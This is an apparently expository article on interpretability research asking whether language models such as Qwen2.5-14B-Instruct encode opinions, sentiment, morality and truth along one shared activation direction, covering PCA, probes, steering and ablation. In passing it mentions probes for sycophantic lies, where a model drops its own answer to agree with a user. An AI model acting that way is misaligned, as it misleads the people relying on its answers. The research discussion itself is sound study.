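# Do language models make evaluative judgments along one shared direction in their activations?

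## The question and the rival accounts

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and people now ask them for many kinds of judgments. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers whether abortion should be a legal option with one letter for support or another for opposition. It also labels news headlines positive or negative. When it completes the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", it gives a higher probability to either "justified" or "wrong". It responds to the statement that "a" comes before "b" with "right" or "wrong".

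These tasks seem quite different, since they involve an opinion on policy, the tone of a headline, the morality of conduct and a fact about the alphabet. But each has two possible verdicts, so a single quantity inside the model, high for one verdict and low for the other, could in principle settle all four. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, tested this model on the policy, headline and alphabet tasks and argued that one dominant direction in its internal activations underlies all three. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used the moral sentence in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, which tested 14 models, including the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B.

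If a model represents "good" and "true" along the same direction in its activations, an engineer who pushes it toward approving of more things may also make it accept more false claims.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers. After each layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation at that layer, also known as the hidden state. The list has 2,048 numbers in OLMo-2 1B, a small research model, and 8,192 in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

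Each layer adds to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than building a new list of activations from scratch. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes how the components of a layer read from the stream and write their outputs back to it, so that later components read the updated version. The model derives its next word from the stream at the last token, so Lu and colleagues took the activations for their axis from that position.

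A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, also written as 2,048 numbers, and an axis is the line that runs both ways along the arrow. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. It is calculated as a dot product, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

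In a three-dimensional example, let the direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. If a cheerful headline produces the activation (2, 1, −1), its projection onto the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0. A gloomy headline with the activation (−1, −2, 3) has a projection of −2.2. If cheerful headlines consistently have high projections and gloomy ones have low projections over hundreds of cases, the direction carries information about sentiment.

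Researchers find such directions in several ways. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) take the difference between the average activations for descriptions of virtuous acts and for descriptions of harmful acts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates labelled examples by learning one weight for each entry of the activation. The learned weights also form a direction. Principal component analysis needs no labels. Lu and colleagues used its first component, PC1, which is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, whatever the cause of the variation.

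The methods so far only read activations. To learn whether a direction affects what the model does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and look at how its answers shift. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. With a strength of 3, the cheerful headline's activation becomes (3.8, 3.4, −1) and its projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Ablation removes the part of the original activation that lies along the direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, −1) and a projection of zero. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal of requests and persona traits among the features that researchers have both read and manipulated this way.

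### Modules, a common scale, or a spectrum

The modular account holds that a model uses separate representations for separate kinds of judgment, and that one can change any of them without changing the others. It descends from a theory of the human mind that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in its classic form in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) goes through the nine features on Fodor's list. One is domain specificity, which means that a module handles only a narrow range of questions. Another, which Fodor thought more or less essential, is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information from the rest of the mind while it works. Some of the best-known evidence comes from brain damage. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces although their cognition is otherwise normal, which suggests that face recognition has its own mechanism.

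Fodor, though, would not have expected to find modules for judgment. He confined them to perception and language. Deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows (botany may turn out to bear on astronomy), and an encapsulated system, which has no access to the rest of memory, could not do that. Evolutionary psychologists extended modules to the whole mind, including reasoning, and likened it to a Swiss Army knife. To make this claim plausible, they had to loosen the definition of a module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense. *Modularity in Cognition* argues that functional specialization was always central to the notion.

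Only the weaker notion carries over easily to a language model. Its components share one residual stream, and nothing in that design prevents a component from reading what earlier ones have written. Researchers can test whether an intervention changes one kind of judgment without changing others, much as a brain injury can impair face recognition but leave other abilities intact. Moral psychologists have a similar dispute. Liga and colleagues cite Elliot Turiel for the view that moral judgment is a separate domain, and Jonathan Haidt for the view that it is one use of a general capacity to evaluate.

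On the shared-axis account, a model computes different kinds of judgment along one direction. Lu and colleagues compare this to the theory of a common currency in neuroscience. According to that theory, people can trade off food against money, or leisure against safety, because the brain puts each option on a single scale of value and compares the results. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the scale must represent how much better one option is than another, since a ranking alone would not amount to a currency.

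Brain imaging gives the theory some support. *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* reports brain scans of people making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. In one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, activity tracked the value people placed on all three. This is not decisive, because an area could respond more strongly to every valuable thing and still have a different pattern of activity for each kind. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* accepts that the same regions encode the value of money, tastes, smells and faces, but questions whether there is a common currency.

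Moral value is hard to fit into a common currency. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, scanned 25 students during two tasks with the same structure. In the financial task, students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that the patient's organs could save between one and ten other people. Instead of the delay, this task varied the patient's criminal record, from nothing to serial murder. A model of the same mathematical form described both sets of choices, but the financial values it yielded correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while the moral values correlated with activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, toward the back of the head. Ugazio and colleagues conclude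 that financial and moral value have at least partly distinct currencies. They also grant that the tasks differed in more than morality, since the moral task was also medical and social.

Another objection comes from the study of learning. Some algorithms adjust the probability of each action directly and never store a value for it, so an agent could choose well without a common currency of value. Sripada replies that these algorithms still learn from a total reward, which adds up different goods on a single scale, so the currency is used during learning and need not be present when the agent chooses. That reply may save the theory for people, but it would not help the shared-axis account, which is about a quantity present in the activations while the model answers. The shared-axis account also claims more than the neuroscience theory it is modeled on, because a currency of value only compares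 options by how good they are, while the shared axis is supposed to cover judgments about things like alphabetical order as well.

The graded account lies between these two. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposed it for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. It holds that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that work in several domains and some that work in only one, all in the same space. The paper's ethical items describe acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, so the hypothesis already covers morality as well as fact. Applying it to opinions and headlines would extend it further.

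### What separate decoding leaves open

Over the past several years, researchers have found directions for sentiment, truth and moral content, mostly in separate studies. Lu and colleagues argue that being able to decode each property does not prove that the model has an independent module for each, because the directions might be different projections of one underlying representation.

Two probes could appear to find separate directions even if both mostly pick up the same one. Suppose the model has one evaluative direction, (1, 0, 0). A probe trained on headlines might find (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a probe trained on factual claims might find (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.64, so they are about 50 degrees apart, although the shared direction is the largest component of each. The remaining 0.6 could be a real signal specific to sentiment or to truth, or it could be an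 accident of the training texts. High accuracy on similar texts is compatible with either.

Probes do pick up such accidents. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes trained on factual sentences without a "not". From layer 4 onward, they separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified nearly all sentences backwards, and the problem went away only in the middle layers. The early probes had found something that tracked truth in the original sentences but falsehood in the negated ones.

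The wording of a prompt raises the same difficulty. The sentence about stolen medicine has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the cue word "morally". Liga and colleagues point out that a component that changes the model's answer might be responding to any of these, and that more prompts of the same kind will not show which. Telling them apart requires prompts about etiquette or prudence, with and without the cue word.

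Similar probes don't prove that a representation is shared, either. Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's performance across domains doesn't show whether those domains share a direction. A probe that works well across domains may be a blend, and narrow directions can exist beside it, while a probe that fails outside its own domain may have missed a general direction. For example, probes for ordinary truth did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

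### What each account predicts

Once we have a direction for each domain, the simplest way to compare them is by the angles between them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, names three possible patterns. The paper defines them for directions that represent different moral concerns, but the definitions can be applied to any set of domains.

In collapse, the directions are nearly identical, and their average cosine approaches 1. In isolation, they are perpendicular, with an average cosine near 0. In integration, they are distinct but positively related, with an average cosine between these values. Reblitz-Richardson also requires the pattern of angles to reflect known relationships among the concerns, which is a stricter test. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a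 cosine of 0.25 is far higher than chance would give, even though it looks close to perpendicular.

Lu and colleagues distinguish the first two accounts by what an intervention should do: steering the representation of value should barely affect judgments of truth if the two are separate, but should shift them systematically if they share a core. The other predictions follow from the accounts in a similar way.

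| Account | Geometry | Steering along one domain's direction | Ablating one domain's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Isolation | Moves that judgment and leaves the others alone | Impairs that judgment only |
| Shared-axis | Collapse | Moves every kind of judgment | Impairs every kind of judgment |
| Graded | Integration | Moves its own judgment, and others to the extent that they share the direction | Impairs its own judgment and partly impairs related ones |

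The ablation column needs the most care, because a model may store the same information in more than one place. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports an example in Qwen3-4B. A probe for sentiment scored 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad something is represented as being, and a new probe trained on the remaining activations scored 0.907. This drop was tiny but clearly larger than the drop from removing a random direction, so the valence direction carried sentiment, but so did many others. If a judgment survives ablation, it may therefore mean that the judgment never used the direction, or that the model could use the same information stored elsewhere. A retrained probe also doesn't show which information the model itself uses. Testing that requires ablating the direction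 while the model runs and checking whether its answers change.

Almost any intermediate result fits the graded account, which is a reason to be wary of it. Two results would count against it, however. If removing the general direction left no domain-specific trace of sentiment, truth or morality, the shared-axis account would be the better description. If no direction worked across domains, even when a probe was trained on all of them at once, the modular account would be better.

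## Extracting a candidate axis

Lu and colleagues first used opinions to search for an axis. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, including the one about abortion, and presented each statement in two formats. In one, the model answers A if it supports the statement and B if it opposes it. In the other, it gives a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

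To define the axis, Lu and colleagues picked 134 of the statements, from 30 of the topics, so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. For each statement, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt at every layer. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), in which the first component, PC1, is the direction along which the 134 activations at a given layer vary most. PCA does not determine which end of PC1 is positive, because a direction and its opposite capture the same variance. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, resolves this by checking which end the positive examples fall on. Lu and colleagues pointed their axis toward the statements that the model supports.

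### Choosing a layer

A model with 48 layers yields 48 candidate axes for each format. The match between projections onto PC1 and the model's decisions improves with depth and stays high in the later layers. Choosing the layer with the best match would therefore favor one near the end, where the model is close to writing its answer.

At each layer, Lu and colleagues correlated the entries of the PC1 from the letter prompts with those of the PC1 from the rating prompts. The correlation peaked at 0.761, at layer 28. If the entries of each PC1 average about zero, the correlation is about equal to the cosine similarity, and the two axes are about 40 degrees apart. A direction that only prepares the letter "A" wouldn't help produce a digit, so a direction that appears in both formats is more likely to represent the model's stance.

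The figure of 0.761 is slightly inflated because it is the highest of 48. Preliminary experiments had also suggested that steering has a stronger effect at layers in this range, so the choice of layer was not fully independent of the steering results.

At layer 28, PC1 accounts for 26.3% of the variance in the activations. A set of 134 points has at most 133 principal components, and if the variance were split equally among them, each would account for less than 1%. PC1 is therefore very large for a single component, although almost three quarters of the variance lies along other directions. Projections onto PC1 have a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision, so a linear prediction from PC1 captures about 80% of the variance in the decision. Every other component has a correlation with the decision weaker than 0.3.

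The other components may still relate to judgment. Lu and colleagues suggest that PC2 encodes how strongly the model judges. Strong support and strong opposition would then both lie at one end of PC2 and lukewarm answers at the other, so PC2 would have almost no linear correlation with the decision. The same pattern could arise if the activations follow an arc as the model's stance moves from opposition to support. PCA needs two straight directions to describe an arc, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Lu and colleagues allow for this and describe their axis as probably the main linear projection of a more complex structure.

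### Why PC1 need not be about judgment

Since PC1 follows whatever varies most, its match with the model's decisions depended partly on the choice of statements.

Suppose that a model supports a share p of the statements and opposes the rest, and that the two groups of activations lie a distance D apart. Put the opposed statements at 0 and the supported ones at D, so that the average is pD. The variance is the average squared distance from that point:

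p(D − pD)² + (1 − p)(pD)² = p(1 − p)D²

With D = 4 and an even split between supported and opposed statements, the variance from judgment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4. Suppose the statements also differ in topic, along a perpendicular direction, with a variance of 2. PC1 then follows the judgment direction, because 4 is greater than 2. But if the model supports 95% of the statements, the variance from judgment falls to 0.95 × 0.05 × 16 = 0.76, and PC1 follows the topic direction. The switch happens at a split of about 85 to 15. D stays at 4 throughout, so PC1 changes only because of the mix of statements, while the model separates support from opposition equally sharply.

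Even when the overall split is even, a model may support most statements on some topics and oppose most on others, which makes judgment and topic correlated. In the balanced example, a correlation of 0.5 would turn PC1 about 27 degrees away from the judgment direction and toward topic. Lu and colleagues' 134 statements average between four and five per topic, which limits the weight of any single topic.

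Earlier work on moral directions shows how much the selection can matter. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied sentence embeddings from BERT, a Google language model. These embeddings are lists of numbers that represent whole sentences. They chose 54 verbs, from "murder" to "congratulate", and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?" The first principal component of the embeddings accounted for 25.64% of the variance. Scores along it had a correlation of 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people on a crowdsourcing site. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Some scores were oddly wrong, such as −0.6 for "eating meat", which most people in the online group approved of.

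When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with random sets of verbs, the first component accounted for only 14.73% of the variance on average. It correlated moderately with the human answers for some sets and not at all for others. So morality was the main direction of variation in BERT's embeddings only when the researchers chose verbs that differed in morality.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan et al., 2024) used the first principal component of embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as a score for wellbeing. The test was whether this score could pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, such as eating a sour apple or a sour Tide pod (a laundry detergent capsule). It was right 73.9% of the time, close to the 74.6% scored by a BERT model trained on the whole dataset. The method used labels only to decide which end of the component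 meant "pleasant" and to set the threshold. Accuracy rose to 81.84% with 300 components, so much of the relevant information lay outside the first.

Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was itself a form of supervision, because its makers had built it to isolate pleasantness. Lu and colleagues' statements were also a form of supervision, because balancing them according to the model's own answers made the decision more likely to dominate the variance. This is a reasonable way to find a decision axis, but the axis is dominant for these statements and not necessarily for the text the model usually processes.

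Researchers have also tried to remove topic from the data altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses contrast pairs, in which the same question is followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what the two texts share, and the first principal component of the differences, found without labels, often tracked truth.

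PCA doesn't always find the evaluative direction, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA then separated the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and PCA recovered her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

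*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a feature common to both texts in a pair, such as the same added word, can still create a difference between them that subtraction doesn't remove. This could happen, for example, if "Banana" changes how the model processes the answer.

The correlation of 0.892 makes such an accident unlikely for Lu and colleagues' axis. PC1 is clearly related to the model's answers, but it is still uncertain which part of the answering process it represents.

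### Using labels instead

A difference of means does not depend on what share of the statements the model supports. In the example above, the average supported statement and the average opposed one are 4 apart whether the model supports half of the statements or 95% of them. However, the method assumes that the two groups differ only in the property of interest. That assumption fails in the example where judgment and topic have a correlation of 0.5, so the difference of means is also wrong there, by about 19 degrees instead of 27.

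Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that if the same vector is added to the activation of every negative example, the difference of means minimizes the expected squared distance to the activation of the paired positive example. This follows because the difference of means equals the average difference within pairs, and an average always minimizes expected squared distance. The result is a good reason to use the difference of means for steering, but it concerns distances between activations and doesn't establish that the model itself uses that direction.

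Im and Li also illustrate how PCA can fail. In their example, the activations vary most along a line nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents the behavior of interest, and PC1 follows that line. The same thing happened with real activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Their prompts ended with an answer letter, so differences between the letters may have caused more variance than differences in corrigibility.

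Some failures of PCA come from applying it to the differences between paired examples. If every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector, the differences have no variance, and PC1 does not exist. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this problem by reversing the sign of each difference at random, which spreads the differences out along the wanted direction. That version of PCA and the difference of means both require two classes of examples, so neither can use graded labels directly. Lu and colleagues applied PCA to the activations themselves, so the same procedure worked for letters and for ratings from 0 to 9.

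A linear probe learns whatever weights best predict the label, which makes it good at separating groups that also differ in other ways. But these weights may not point along the direction in which the model represents the property. For example, an activation might have two entries, where the first is the model's stance, +1 or −1, plus some unrelated noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the stance perfectly, so the ideal probe has the weights (1, −1). But the stance affects only the first entry, so its direction is (1, 0). The probe is 45 degrees off because its second weight only cancels noise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, describes such weights as filtering a signal instead of representing it, and includes a method that uses regression to recover the signal's direction.

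The difference of means gives the right answer in this example, (2, 0), because the noise averages out. But it is worse at telling individual cases apart, because the noise remains in each case's projection. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real activations. On datasets where steering worked poorly, the positive and negative examples could overlap along the difference of means but not along the direction a classifier learned.

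*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. It measured how well each direction detected a concept in a text, and how well adding that direction to the activations made the model write about the concept while staying fluent and on task. The table shows the averages beside Im and Li's results for Meta's Llama-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about two behaviors.

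| Method | Detection, Wu and colleagues (0.5 is chance) | Steering, Wu and colleagues (0 to 2) | Steering toward refusal, Im and Li | Steering toward corrigibility, Im and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 90% | 90% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 80% | 82% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 66% | 62% |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well, as one would expect if many of its weights cancel noise. PCA did badly at both detection and steering. But Wu and colleagues computed PC1 only from texts that contained the concept, and texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, differ in many ways besides how much they are about the bridge. Lu and colleagues used one prompt template and a balanced set of answers, which suits PCA much better.

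PCA also has an advantage for Lu and colleagues, whose claim is about a dominant dimension. To show that the decision is the largest source of variation, they have to look at the variance, which PCA does. A supervised method returns a direction for any labels, even if the labelled property contributes little to the activations.

Still, different methods can give very different directions for supposedly the same property. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a difference-of-means direction and a first principal component from the same 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness. In two models, the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet steering with either one had similar measured effects.

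Venkatesh and Kurapath explain this with linear algebra. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activation has an effect of approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the model's output responds. If another vector w has no effect, so that Jw = 0, then v + w has the same effect as v. Infinitely many vectors share this effect, and we cannot tell from the output alone which one the model uses. The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument, because two vectors would also have similar effects if neither did much.

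The choice between PCA and a difference of means should matter less for Lu and colleagues' statements. Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the decision add up to at most 1. The difference of means weights each component by its correlation with the decision times its standard deviation, and PC1 has the largest standard deviation. The cosine between PC1 and the difference of means is therefore at least PC1's correlation with a two-way decision. If that correlation is about 0.89, the two directions are at most about 27 degrees apart. So a difference of means between supported and opposed statements would give roughly the same axis, and would share any problem that comes from where in the prompt the researchers read the activations.

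### What the last token holds

Lu and colleagues describe the last token of the prompt as the position that contains the model's final decision state. But a decision differs from the evaluation that leads to it. A model might represent a policy's unfairness along one set of directions and a headline's cheerfulness along another, and convert both into a common signal only when it has to choose an answer. PC1 at the last token could be that common signal.

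If PC1 is a late decision variable, finding it in several tasks would show that they share a final stage. The evaluations that feed into that stage could still be separate, so the finding would not settle the dispute between the modular and shared-axis accounts.

In the letter prompts, A always means support, so those prompts alone cannot distinguish a direction for support from a direction for the letter A. The ratings make the letter an unlikely explanation, but the model still has to decide how far it supports the statement. The two formats therefore do not show whether PC1 represents an evaluation, a decision or a general tendency to say yes.

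Lu and colleagues' interpretation is close to the decision reading. They describe the axis as a control signal for assent, which seems to determine whether the model endorses or rejects a proposition. They predict that it will have little influence on tasks that don't call for a stance, such as "3 + 8 = ?".

In older work on embeddings, Schramowski and colleagues found a moral direction in BERT's embeddings of questions such as "Should I lie?" BERT embedded these questions without having to answer them, so the direction cannot be a signal for an upcoming answer. This suggests that evaluative content can be a major source of variation before any decision, at least in a different kind of model and for carefully chosen verbs.

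One could test this directly in Qwen by putting the statement before the instructions and reading the activation at the statement's last token. Because the model processes text from left to right, that activation can't depend on the instructions. If its projection onto the axis already predicted whether the model would later support the statement, the axis would carry an evaluation that the model makes without being asked for one. If projections predicted this only after the instructions, the decision reading would be more plausible.

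## Measuring whether two axes are the same

Lu and colleagues call the axis from the opinion prompts the Judgment Axis. To compare opinions with other kinds of judgment, they extracted two more axes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For the Valence Axis, the model labelled 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the Objective Truth Axis, it answered "right" or "wrong" to 100 statements about the alphabetical order of two letters, half of them true. Each axis is the PC1 of the activations from its task.

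Lu and colleagues then projected the activations for the words onto both the Valence Axis and the Judgment Axis, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.964. They did the same for the alphabet statements with the Objective Truth Axis and the Judgment Axis, and those scores correlated at 0.995. Because of these results, they renamed the Judgment Axis the Valence-Assent Axis.

Their supplement also compares the axes directly, by correlating the 5,120 numbers in one axis with the 5,120 in the other. These correlations are much lower, at 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. If we treat them as cosines, the Judgment Axis is about 56 degrees from the Valence Axis and 50 degrees from the Objective Truth Axis. All eight models show a gap of this kind. In the table, "scores" are correlations between projections and "axes" are similarities between directions. The last column compares the opinion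 axis from the letter prompts with the one from the 0-to-9 ratings.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Valence, scores | Valence, axes | Truth, scores | Truth, axes | Opinions in two formats, axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.731 |
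| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 | 0.703 |

Correlations between scores range from 0.861 to 0.993 for valence and from 0.741 to 0.999 for truth. Similarities between axes range from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth. A further truth task used 1,000 sums, half of them wrong (such as "1+2=4"). The correlation on this task, presumably between scores, was 0.988 in Qwen2.5-14B and above 0.78 in every model.

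The last column is a useful baseline because only the answer format changes, while the opinions stay the same. Its average is 0.76, compared with 0.56 for valence and 0.58 for truth, so changing the kind of judgment usually moves the axis further than changing the answer format does. The comparison slightly favors the last column because Lu and colleagues picked layers where the two formats matched well.

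Qwen2.5-3B is an exception. Its opinion axis from the letter prompts is closer to its alphabet axis (0.804) than to the axis from its own ratings (0.748). The letter prompts and the alphabet questions both call for one of two answers, so some of the similarity may come from making a two-way choice.

### Why the scores agree when the axes differ

A correlation between scores depends on the activations as well as on the axes. Let u and v be two directions of length 1. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. The scores on u have the variance uᵀSu, and the covariance between the scores on u and on v is uᵀSv. The correlation between the scores is therefore

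r = uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu × vᵀSv)

The cosine similarity is simply uᵀv, which leaves S out.

In each of these comparisons, one axis is the PC1 of the same activations that receive the scores, which simplifies the formula. Let u be that PC1, and let c be its cosine with v. Then v has a part of length c along u and a remainder of length √(1 − c²) at right angles to u. Scores on PC1 have no correlation with scores on any direction at right angles to it, so the remainder contributes nothing to the covariance. It only adds variance to the scores on v, which lowers the correlation. If k is the variance along the remainder's direction divided by the variance along u, then

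r = c / √(c² + (1 − c²)k)

For the truth comparison, c is 0.64. Suppose that k is 0.01, so that the activations vary 100 times as much along their PC1 as along the remainder. Then r = 0.64 / √(0.4096 + 0.0059), or about 0.993. Two axes that are 50 degrees apart can thus give nearly identical scores. Even much smaller cosines can produce high correlations:

| Cosine between the axes | r if k = 0.01 | r if k = 0.1 | r if k = 1 |
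|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

We can also solve the formula for k using the published figures for Qwen2.5-14B, which gives about 0.007 for the alphabet statements and 0.034 for the words. The alphabet statements therefore vary less than 1% as much along the remainder of the Judgment Axis as along their own PC1.

The remainder has a cosine of √(1 − 0.64²), or 0.77, with the Judgment Axis, which is PC1 of the opinion activations. Along any direction with that cosine, the opinions have at least 0.77², or 59%, of the variance they have along PC1. So the remainder is a major direction of variation among the opinions, but the alphabet statements hardly vary along it.

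Suppose that the Judgment Axis combines a general signal for acceptance with something specific to opinions on policy. Statements about the alphabet wouldn't vary in the policy-specific part, so their scores would reflect only the general signal. The correlation would then be close to 1, and the measure wouldn't detect the policy-specific part. With a k of 100, the same two axes would have a correlation of only 0.08. Scoring the opinions on the Objective Truth Axis as well would be a useful check, since they do vary in the part that the two axes don't share.

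However, the 59% is variance within the sample. With only 134 statements in 5,120 dimensions, PC1 also reflects chance features of those particular statements, and some of the remainder could be such noise.

### Comparing the figures with chance

A correlation of 0.995 should be compared with the correlation a random direction would have with PC1, which is typically not zero. In d dimensions, a random direction has a squared cosine with PC1 of about 1/d, and its scores have a variance of about T/d, where T is the total variance of the activations. If PC1 has variance λ, the squared correlation is about (λ/d) / (T/d) = λ/T, which is the share of the variance that PC1 accounts for. Ignoring its sign, a random direction's typical correlation with PC1 is therefore about the square root of that share.

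PC1's share of the variance in the opinions is 26.3%, and the square root of that share is 0.51. If the rest of the variance lies along many directions, about one random direction in 20 would have a correlation above 0.76. The number of dimensions cancels out, so this chance level does not fall in larger models.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the comparisons use activations for words and alphabet statements, where PC1's share of the variance may differ. The alphabet statements vary only in their letters and in whether they are true, so one direction could easily account for more of their variance. If PC1's share were 60%, the typical correlation would be 0.77.

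At a share of 26.3%, random directions would practically never reach 0.964 or 0.995, so chance doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The truth correlation of 0.741 in Llama-3.1-8B is weaker evidence, because about one random direction in 15 would match it at the same share.

Cosines are a much better guide to whether two axes are related at all, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. In 5,120 dimensions, its typical size is about 0.014. The lowest similarity among the eight models is 0.327, more than 20 times that, so the Judgment Axis is clearly related to the other two axes in every model.

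Two directions could still be similar for a trivial reason. If two unit vectors both have 0.7 in the same position and nothing else in common, their cosine is about 0.49. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions, often between one and three, dominated cosine similarities in four older language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. These dimensions tended to track word position or punctuation, and they influenced the models' predictions less than they influenced the cosines.

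Their cosines were between token activations. PCA removes one source of the problem by subtracting the average activation, but it doesn't remove a dimension that varies widely between prompts. Such a dimension could bring the PC1 of every task closer to it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large activations in the middle layers, one or two components could account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

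The Judgment Axis predicts the model's decisions too well to be merely a rogue dimension, but a rogue dimension could still account for part of its similarity to the other axes. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing the activations, or rescaling every entry to have the same variance. After they did this, cosines matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. Applying PCA to standardized activations would show how much of the 0.64 comes from a few large entries.

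### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

Ying and colleagues call the correlation between scores the Mahalanobis cosine similarity and use it to predict whether a truth probe will work in a new domain. They take a probe trained on one kind of truth and a reference probe trained on another, and compute S from test data of the second kind. The similarity between the two probes predicts how well the first will perform on that data.

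Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Most of the ordinary cosines were close to zero, even where transfer was excellent. A probe for definitional truth, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements, while a probe for sycophantic lies scored only 0.60 on definitional ones.

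Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to activations varying along only a small number of directions. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe can have almost any weights in the remaining dimensions without changing its scores much, but those weights still affect its cosine with another probe. In simulations with five types of data, the Mahalanobis measure had an R² of at least 0.957, while the R² for ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.012.

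This is the best reason to take the high correlations for the Judgment Axis seriously and to suspect that the lower cosines understate the agreement. But it applies less well to PCA than to probes. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, so apart from sampling error it doesn't have large weights in dimensions where the data used to compute it hardly vary.

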